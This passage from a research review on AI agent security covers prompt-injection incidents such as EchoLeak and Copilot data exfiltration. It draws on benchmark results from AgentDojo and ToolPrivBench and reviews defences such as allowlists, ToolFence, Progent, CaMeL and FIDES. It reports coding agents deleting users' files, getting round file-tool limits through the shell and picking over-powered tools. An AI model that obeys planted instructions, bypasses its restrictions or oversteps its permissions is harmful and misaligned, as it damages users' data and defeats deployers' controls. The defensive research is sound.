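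Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, the default settings were enough to leave customers open to the attack. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside email out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then ignore relevant messages from customers and suppliers.

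Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft's product had a related flaw a year later. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a prepared link made Copilot search for the user's data and put it into outgoing requests. Microsoft fixed this flaw too, and again there were no reports of real attacks. ThaiCERT advised administrators to look for abnormal connections to Microsoft's Bing image service, which suggests the data could again leave through one of Microsoft's own addresses.

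Demonstrations like these are frequent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Such demonstrations establish that an attack path exists in a live product, and they usually document the set-up better than a victim does. But the researchers choose the target, the user's request and the planted text, so a success does not indicate how often a real attacker would succeed.

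Published cases also leave out most of the evidence in favour of tight settings. If a payment limit stops a theft, the owner may never notice the attempt and has little reason to announce it. A data leak can go unnoticed too. Most cases that become public are ones where a protection was missing or failed and somebody found out. They are good evidence about how damage happens, but a deployer can't use them to estimate how much a given setting lowers the odds of damage.

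### How users set their permissions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a shell command, and the user can tell it to stop asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures, published in August, for how many users do this.

| What users did | Share | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a rule by hand that allows shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
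| Bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Started with permission checks off | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| Approved the request | 97% | Permission prompts |

The first figure would matter little if the rules were narrow, since a rule that lets the agent list files without asking is harmless in most settings. But 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the second kind of rule essentially equivalent to the first, since a Python program can delete files or contact a website as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, 48% of active users let the agent run almost anything without asking; otherwise, about 24%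 do. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The 25% figure is more useful than the 62% for judging exposure because it counts sessions. The 62% includes people who switched off the prompts once, perhaps for a short job, as well as people who never see a prompt. Neither figure shows what kind of machine the agent was running on, and a session without checks is much less dangerous on a disposable machine with no credentials than on a laptop with the user's email and company files.

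The 97% approval rate is also ambiguous, since users may be approving requests without reading them, or nearly all the requests may be safe. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine, but notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is longer and invites discussion, so the two rates are not directly comparable. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most approved a planted dangerous command, which makes inattention more plausible.

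Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automated approval, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The numbers are still better evidence of what users do than a survey would be, because they record behaviour rather than what users remember. They are partly out of date because, since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans start with automated approval unless the user has chosen another default, and the broadest allow-rules have no effect in that mode. Users of coding agents from OpenAI, Google and other companies may have quite different habits.

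### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Weak settings matter even without an attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a common nickname for running an agent with all approvals switched off. GitHub's public bug trackers supplied 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of vulnerabilities. The reports covered 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61).

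Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any impact. Zhong and colleagues labelled the first 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. A report could have several causes, so the counts by cause overlap.

| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The agent program's safeguards or permission rules fell short | 218 |
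| The model acted wrongly | 168 |
| – including cases where it followed injected text | 21 |
| User review fell short | 105 |
| – including actions approved automatically | 80 |
| – including prompts too uninformative to judge | 31 |

Prompt injection was a factor in only 7% of the reports. The model's own mistakes were far more common. In one case, an incorrectly quoted command wiped an entire drive. The same settings limit both kinds of damage, since an agent whose credentials don't allow it to delete a file can't delete it by mistake or because of an injected prompt. For many deployers, accidents may be a stronger reason than prompt injection to restrict an agent.

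The 105 reports linked to user review involve two problems. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because a session could otherwise bring hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading more carefully would not have helped much in those 31 cases, because the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files.

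The reports also describe restrictions that could be bypassed. In 77 of them, the agent program limited its built-in file tools, but the agent could do the same thing through the shell. For instance, if the file-reading tool refused to open a password file, the agent could print the file with a shell command. In another 52, the program filtered commands by their wording but missed other ways of producing the same effect. These failures support OWASP's advice against giving an agent a shell when a narrower tool would do.

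Tighter settings also caused problems. Permission rules that did not fit the task contributed to 130 reports, some because they allowed too much and others because they allowed too little. Users tended to turn off sandboxes that repeatedly blocked legitimate work. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that it could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Deployers therefore have to consider whether users can work under a restriction without switching it off.

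It is tempting to conclude from the 80 reports that automatic approval makes harm more likely. That depends on how common it was among people who had no trouble. Let *q* be the share of harm reports that involve automatic approval, and *p* the share of all sessions that use it. If people report harm equally often in both groups, the risk in an automatically approved session is *R* times the risk in any other, where

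R = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Taking all 290 reports, *q* is 80/290, or about 28%. The result depends heavily on *p*:

| If automatic approval covers this share of sessions | R |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 |

So the same 80 reports could mean that automatic approval more than triples the risk, makes almost no difference or cuts the risk by more than half. Anthropic's figure of 25% would put *R* close to 1, but it comes from one product, counts only sessions that began with checks off and covers a different period. Users who turn off approvals may also give their agents longer and riskier jobs. Measuring the effect would require the settings of comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong, which public complaints do not include.

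### Surveys of organisations

Surveys also include organisations that have had no incident, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports an October survey of 1,100 decision-makers in IT and security. It found that 70% of organisations let AI take some decisions or actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. The article summarises this more broadly, as 70% letting agents act without human sign-off. An organisation that now lets an agent reset a test server, but has a person approve every payment, would count towards the 70%.

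In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 70% of respondents said AI could act with human approval in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. Only 14% said it could take some actions independently. This is close to the opposite of the other survey's 70% finding, but both could be accurate. The other survey covered whether approval rules had loosened anywhere over the past year, while Darktrace asked how AI works in one sensitive job today.

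The October survey's other answers are more useful for judging deployment settings. 84% of respondents said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Roughly a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar numbers said one had reached data it should not have seen or started an action nobody had approved. About a quarter named defining exactly what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least chosen option, even though most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

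These are self-reports, and respondents may not know what their organisation's agents are doing. The 49% may be too high, since someone who has never tried to reconstruct an agent's actions can't be sure that the records are complete. The survey also does not separate prompt injection from ordinary mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong database because of a vague request would count toward the same one-quarter figure as an agent sent there by a planted message.

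Security vendors pay for or distribute many such surveys. Netskope, for example, has a branded edition of Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity respondents. Vendors have a reason to ask questions that make the danger look large and to publicise the most alarming answers.

Survey results also depend on who is surveyed. A press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, describes an Economist Enterprise study of 804 senior managers, supported by Rubrik, which sells software for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes. Every respondent worked at an organisation with annual revenue of at least US$500 million that already had agents running. The results can describe large firms that have adopted agents, but they should not be assumed to apply to a small business deciding whether to adopt one.

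### How often attackers try

Public counts of injection attempts against real agents are scarce. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. This is evidence of intent and is consistent with the attacks on Cline and Bankr, but it does not show how often attempts occur. The 21 reports that Zhong and colleagues linked to prompt injection do not show this either, because they include attacks demonstrated by security researchers.

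Bargury found that the day before the attack on Cline, the same GitHub account had tried a different kind of injection, aimed at ordinary scripts, on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. Three accounts tried such attacks there. Some people evidently go from project to project looking for automation that runs strangers' text, so even a little-known public project can attract an attempt.

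A count of attempts would still be hard to interpret. A scan of the web could find pages with planted instructions, but many of them might be jokes or tests, and most might never reach an agent that could do any harm. The scan would also miss email and private documents, where an attacker can target a particular victim. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. For example, Bankr's agent sent away more than $150,000 after a single reply from Grok.

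Deployers who repeat the calculation for the two email assistants therefore have to guess how many hostile messages will arrive. They can estimate how often the model will obey those messages a little more easily, because developers publish attack tests. They can directly look up only what the agent can access, and the Cline case shows that even this requires checking more than the agent's own list of permissions.

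## Experiments that restrict which tools an agent can use

Unlike incident reports, experiments can measure how much tighter permissions help, because they can change only an agent's permissions. Alhindi, who built the accounts-payable team, ran such an experiment on the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Changing only the permissions

Alhindi used two of AgentDojo's four settings, the bank and the Slack chat system. Together they have 37 user tasks and 249 attack cases. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, and the seL4 kernel enforced its permissions.

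The agent could call every tool in its setting in one version of the experiment, and only the tools that AgentDojo's reference solution uses for the task in the other. Both versions used the same prompt, which described every tool, so a fooled model could still try to call a forbidden one. Each case ran three times per version, which gives 747 attacked runs in each.

| Outcome | All tools | Only the task's tools |
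|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

The drop in attack success was about the same size in each of the three rounds, so chance can't explain it. The move to seL4 can't explain it either, because attacks succeeded 52% of the time when the same agent ran on ordinary AgentDojo with every tool. During the attacks, the hijacked model attempted 2,095 calls to tools it did not have, and the kernel refused them all.

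It is less certain that the permissions reduced task completion. Without an attack, completion fell by ten percentage points, but a drop that large would appear about 27% of the time even if the permissions had no effect. The experiment also had only 37 tasks, which may be too few to reliably detect a real drop of that size. Tasks could fail when the model tried to use a tool that it could see but was not allowed to use.

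The 7% figure somewhat overstates how much protection the permissions give, because gpt-4o-mini did not always carry out attacks that its permissions allowed. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that does the user's task and then makes every call the attacker needs, as if the attacker controlled the agent completely. With all tools available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. When only the task's tools were available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) and let 67 through. So the permissions alone would limit even an attacker who always persuaded the model to a success rate of about 27%, whichever model the agent used. That limit depends on AgentDojo's list of attacker goals, because an attacker who knew which tools the agent had could pick a goal that needed only those tools.

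Every attack that got through used only tools that the user's task needed, and about half used the payment tool with the attacker as the recipient. Stopping those attacks requires a separate check on the tool's arguments. The kernel blocked a smaller share of the scripted attacks in the bank (68%) than in Slack (80%), probably because many banking tasks involve sending money.

The permissions in this experiment came from known solutions, so they were about as narrow as the tasks allowed. Most deployers have to grant broader permissions, so more attacks will need only actions the agent is allowed to take. The experiment also covers just one older model and half of AgentDojo's settings.

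### Having a model write the list

Outside a benchmark, someone has to write the allowlist, the list of tools the agent may call. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, used a language model, GPT-5.2, to write it. The model read the user's request and a description of every available tool, then wrote a plan listing the tools the task should need, any argument values the request fixed, and any order the steps had to follow. The model wrote the plan before the agent read any outside data, so planted text could not add a tool to it. Ordinary code then compared each of the agent's calls with the plan.

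In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the email addresses of the other guests at a networking event and a summary of the event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an outside address. The agent tries to follow it, but the check blocks the call because sending email isn't in the plan.

Shavit did not run the agent again with the check in place. Instead, the study replayed published AgentDojo logs of an agent that used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It counted an attack as stopped if the check would have flagged the first malicious call, either by blocking it or by marking it for review. These are the results for 76 tasks that played no part in the design of the check:

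| Rules in force | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Allowlist | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Allowlist, argument limits and order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The allowlist alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the total reduction. The other two rules stop another seven percentage points of attacks, but they flag an extra 24% of legitimate tasks. The rule on the order of steps has the worst trade-off, because agents often do a job correctly in a different order from the plan.

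Both columns can be wrong because a replay does not show what an agent would do after a call is blocked. The agent might find another way to do what the attacker wants, so the real attack rate could be higher. It might also find another way to finish the user's task, so some flagged tasks might still be completed.

AgentDojo includes a simpler protection of the same kind, a tool filter. A model reads the user's request and picks the relevant tools, and the agent receives only those. Shavit rescored published runs of the filter on the same 76 tasks. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. When nobody attacked, the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 67.1% for the unprotected agent. A classifier that looked for injected text let slightly more attacks succeed (7.9%) but cut task completion to 42.1%.

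The filter's figures come from live runs, so they are more trustworthy than the replayed ones. Shavit does not claim that the full set of checks beats the filter. The filter looks like the better starting point for a deployer with limited time, since it gave most of the protection with no visible loss of useful work.

The filter may also have interfered less with the agent's work than Alhindi's permissions did because it hid the unneeded tools, so the agent couldn't waste steps trying to use them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) recommends hiding tools for security as well, because it considers every tool an agent can see a form of temporary authority. A deployer can combine the two methods by showing the agent only the tools it needs and having the surrounding software refuse calls to any others.

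### Whether newer models still need the limits

Shavit also ran a small live test with GPT-5.2 as the agent, using ten tasks with two attacker goals each. The planted text reached the model in all 20 runs, but the model never followed it. There were no successful attacks for a protection to prevent, so the test stopped there.

Twenty runs are too few to call the model safe, since a true success rate as high as 14% could still produce no successes. The attack was also the same standard text that had worked on the 2024 model, and attacks written for the situation can succeed much more often. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers, with tools for managing cloud services, databases, email and files. A language model wrote the malicious requests and gave each one a plausible reason.

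Without added protections, the attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average across four models. GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, carried out 90% of them when it chose its tools one step at a time and 71% when it first wrote a plan. Planning ahead also helped Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Max, but not DeepSeek-v3. The models, tools and attacks differ from those in Shavit's test, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, the zero in that test may be partly due to the familiar attack text.

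If fewer attacks succeed against newer models, tool limits will prevent fewer of them, even if they stop the same proportion. If tool limits stopped 73% of the attacks that succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, as they did with the scripted attacker, the 3.77% success rate that OpenAI reports for hidden instructions would fall to about 1%. That is a reduction of less than three percentage points, compared with the 41 points that Alhindi measured. Whether it is worth the tasks the agent could no longer complete then depends mostly on how much damage one successful attack could do.

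### Telling the model to use less power

Another approach is to leave all the tools in place and tell the model to prefer the least powerful one that works. Many models do not do this by themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks with no attacker. In one task, the user wants to change an employee's manager, and any of six tools can do it. Three are ordinary tools that make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks. The other three are more powerful and bypass those checks, for example by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, but a second call works.

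Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models turned to powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, turned to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13, and did so after trying two in 35.

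Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models different kinds of guidance on the same tasks. One was an instruction to follow the principle of least privilege and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. Another was a label on each tool showing its level of power, such as "write, cost 3/10". For each of six models, the table gives the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool at any point, although no task required one.

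| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The benchmark's own measure makes guidance look more effective, because it does not count uses of a powerful tool after the model has tried every ordinary one. By that measure, the two kinds of guidance together cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate from 38.4% to 2.9%. But the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks, mostly after each ordinary tool had failed once. Labels alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools. The labels' content did have some effect, since labels with irrelevant information (a response time) did not reduce early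 use of powerful tools in any model.

Parkinson and colleagues did not test an enforced limit, but if the agents had held permissions for only the three ordinary tools, every number in the table would have been zero and every task would still have been possible. The best guidance leaves the figures two or three percentage points above zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 39 to 63 points above zero for the other four. The gap could be wider under attack, because planted text can include arguments against the instruction.

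An instruction can still steer an agent toward one of several tools it legitimately holds, which permissions can't do. The instruction also made some models more persistent. Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it finished only 19.9% of tasks. When told to retry at the same level, it finished 32.0%.

Training can build in the same preference, but the type of training matters. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%.

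Even targeted training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, rewarding it for finishing without excess authority. On 500 new tasks in the same environment, the share of runs that finished safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The untrained model had received the same least-privilege instruction, so the gain came from training. On ToolPrivBench, where a lower rate is better, the trained model was no better than the original (45.0% against 45.2%). Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1%, or 26.7% when the model was also given an instruction. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not in place of them.

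### Testing whether a permission is needed

A deployer can sometimes find out whether a permission is necessary by taking it away. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, use this idea to check the rule files that coding agents read. These are text files in a software project that describe its conventions and procedures. An attacker who can edit one might add an order to upload the project's files to another computer before starting any work. The test works as follows:

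1. A language model lists the permissions that the rule file asks for.
2. The agent does a coding task in a sandbox that grants them all.
3. The agent does the same task again from the same starting point, with one permission removed. This step repeats for each permission on the list.
4. Ordinary software tests check whether the code from each run works.

Write *A* for everything the agent can do in the full sandbox, and *A₋ₚ* for what it can do after losing permission *p*. The permission is unnecessary for the task if the code from both runs passes the tests and

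*A₋ₚ* ⊊ *A*

which means that removing *p* really took some access away. The condition is there because permissions overlap. If an agent may read a whole folder, removing its separate permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, and a successful second run would prove nothing.

The method flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. However, Shi and colleagues used only one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. That task needs very little access, so almost any extra permission a file requests will be unnecessary. This makes attacks easy to catch, but the test would also flag a legitimate rule about publishing a new release. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how many of the harmless files requested unusual access.

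The same approach could help a deployer reduce an agent's standing permissions, provided the test tasks resemble the agent's real work. Each result applies only to removing one permission while keeping the others. For example, an agent with two editing tools can still finish after losing either one, but not after losing both. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since agents sometimes fail for unrelated reasons.

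### Knowing in advance which tools a task needs

One fixed allowlist works poorly when people ask an agent for many different things. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 legitimate requests for agents with 122 tools. The average request needed between five and six tools, and the 100 requests used 96 different combinations. Any single list that covered all these requests would give each of them many tools it did not need. Real requests are probably more repetitive, because the study drew server combinations at random and rejected near-duplicates.

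Permissions can instead be set for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared this with limits based on an employee's role. It used 600 written requests from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Compared with giving the agent all 15, role limits removed 27.9% of the access, with dangerous permissions weighted more heavily. Adding a program that predicts each task's permissions from the text of the request raised this to 84.4%. The 84.4% includes any removed permissions that the task needed.

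Noyan measured these mistakes separately on 100 requests held back for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, left out a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. A much smaller model trained for the job left out a necessary permission in 21% and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for using such a system at work. Fewer than 10% of tasks could have a missing permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that are correct, had to be at least 90%. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings tried.

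Shavit's plans failed at a similar rate, leaving out a necessary tool in at least 15% of legitimate tasks, even though a more capable model wrote them. When a tool is missing, either the task fails or someone has to be asked to approve more access.

Making the predictions more generous helps only up to a point, because a model can be both too strict and too lax about the same task. Tu and Tu cite the AuthBench test, in which frontier models withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) concludes from similar evidence that permission can't be treated as a single scale from cautious to permissive.

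Better models may reduce these errors, but some of the missing information is not in the request. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a colleague's latest email asks, nobody can list the right tools until the agent has read the email. If the agent can add tools at that point, a planted message can influence which ones it gets. Otherwise, the agent has to start with more tools than it will probably need or stop to ask the user.

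Users also rarely list forbidden actions, so a coding agent has to guess the limits of its task, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out. In the paper's example, three of four coding agents deleted an old settings file they should have left alone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that fill such gaps with the user's general preferences. One, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes any tool call those rules don't approve to an assistant that can consult the user.

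A missing permission can make a task impossible, which is easy to mistake for a failure by the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) therefore checks whether each coding task in its benchmark has a solution under the strictest policy before evaluating any agent. A deployer who sees more failures after tightening an agent's permissions could run the same check before attributing them to the model.

One way to block fewer legitimate tasks is to restrict only the tools that can change something or send something out. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand and found that 44 only read the user's own data. When the agent could use those 44 freely, the allowlist blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks, down from 16.2%. Attacks reached their harmful step 9.6% of the time in both cases. Fetching web pages had to stay restricted because it can leak data.

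The drawback is that the agent can then collect private information the task does not need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts can infer facts that no single source reveals. If the task also requires sending a message, an attacker who takes control of that message can steal anything the agent was free to read.

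## Experiments that check what an agent sends and where its data came from

A list of permitted tools cannot stop an agent that has a payment tool from paying the wrong person. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) sorted AgentDojo's original 629 attack cases. In 85 of them, the attacker needs only tools that the user's task already requires, and changes an argument (a value passed to the tool), such as the recipient of a payment. The bank and Slack settings account for 61 of these cases, which is close to the 67 attacks that got past the kernel in Alhindi's scripted test of the same two settings.

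To stop these attacks, the software around the agent has to check what each call contains, where its data came from, or what leaves the system.

### Rules on arguments

The simplest check is a fixed rule about values. For a household's payment agent, it might be:

allow *send_money* if recipient ∈ {landlord, power company} and amount ≤ $500

If a planted message names an account the rule doesn't allow, the rule blocks the payment even if the message fools the model. But someone has to write the rule, and it also blocks legitimate payments, such as the first one to a new plumber.

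*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write such rules for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule so that messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger. If that order fools the model, the model may propose adding the tool that sends email.

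Ordinary code checks each proposal before it takes effect. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* applies automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or under a preset rule, so planted text cannot silently widen the agent's permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested several versions on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent:

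| Rules in force | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Updated during the task, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated during the task, with a careful person reviewing the first policy and every widening | 0% |

The researchers report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Their main result, 1.0%, comes from a setting with automatic approval, which they chose to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval removes the guarantee, so the 1.0% mainly shows that GPT-4o writes good rules. The 0% result assumes a reviewer who never approves an attacker's address. That reviewer would have little to read, since only 6% of the updates widened the policy.

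*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee is only as good as the written policy, which is true of every system of this kind. It also objects that text planted in a tool's result might lead the update step to relax the policy. Progent compares the old and new policies and would flag such a change, so this objection matters only if the approver then accepts the change.

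Fixed values don't help when nobody knows the right value in advance. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Li and colleagues' system, ToolFence, requires each sensitive argument to be either an exact value from the user's request or a value that a named tool returned during the task. It also limits how many times the call may run. In this example, ToolFence allows a payment to the account in the bill but blocks a payment of the same amount to an account from another message.

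On AgentDojo, averaged over six styles of attack, the figures before and after adding ToolFence were:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 55.2% |

Completion under attack rose because an agent that meets a refusal can go back to the user's task.

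Li and colleagues also tested the Llama model with parts of the system removed one at a time. They used a second benchmark, ASB, which includes instructions planted in an agent's memory. The full system cut successful attacks from 45.4% to 5.1%. Without the checks on argument values, 24.0% of attacks succeeded, so the checks stopped many attacks in this test. They barely affected task completion under attack, which was 45.0% without them and 44.3% with the full system.

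ToolFence also lets a separate language model grant a permission that the agent needs but the original plan left out. Without this option, task completion under attack fell to 35.8%. But an attacker can try to manipulate the reviewing model too. In AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread planted text over several emails and files, a harmful step can look like a necessary part of the job. ToolFence reduced the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%.

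A rule about where data comes from also can't detect a false value from the right source. In one of Li and colleagues' test tasks, the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's, and ToolFence allowed the payments.

### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

Another approach is to settle the agent's actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle:

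| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any tool returns data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
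| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another with no tools reads outside text | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the earlier step, such as a database search |

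Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant reads the calendar and then sends one message to the boss's address. Planted text in a calendar entry can't make the assistant add a recipient or call another tool, but it can change the content of the message.

Every pattern makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. An agent that handles only a few kinds of request loses little. For example, a customer-service bot that links users to their last order or the password page can work as an action selector.

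### CaMeL

A fixed plan is not enough to protect an agent when the plan uses a value from an outside source. Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting minutes to a client whose address is in a recent email. An attacker who can put a false address in that email will receive the minutes, even though the agent follows its plan.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this by labelling data. It would handle the request as follows:

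1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, send the minutes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and the people who may read it. The minutes might carry the label "company file, readable by those who attended".
4. A second model with no tools extracts the address from the email. The address inherits the email's label, so the interpreter still knows that it came from outside.
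5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. If the minutes may go only to people who attended, and the address belongs to someone else, it blocks the call or asks the user.

The planning model never reads the email, so text in the email can't add a step to the plan. The labels then limit what an attacker can do through the planned steps.

When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with any of the four models. But even without an attack, task completion fell from 66.3% to 43.1% with Qwen3-max and from 59.8% to 37.1% with Llama. In a timed subset, a run with CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unprotected agent and 10.3 for ToolFence. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, so CaMeL's developers might have got better results from it.

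CaMeL fails some of the lost tasks because of its design. Its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so it cannot handle a request to do everything on a to-do list.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft. Its planning model still chooses one step at a time, but the software hides untrusted results from it. The planning model receives only a variable name, such as "body of email 1", which it can pass to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. The planning model can also read a variable's contents, but from then on the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted.

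Each piece of data carries two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

The software then applies two rules:

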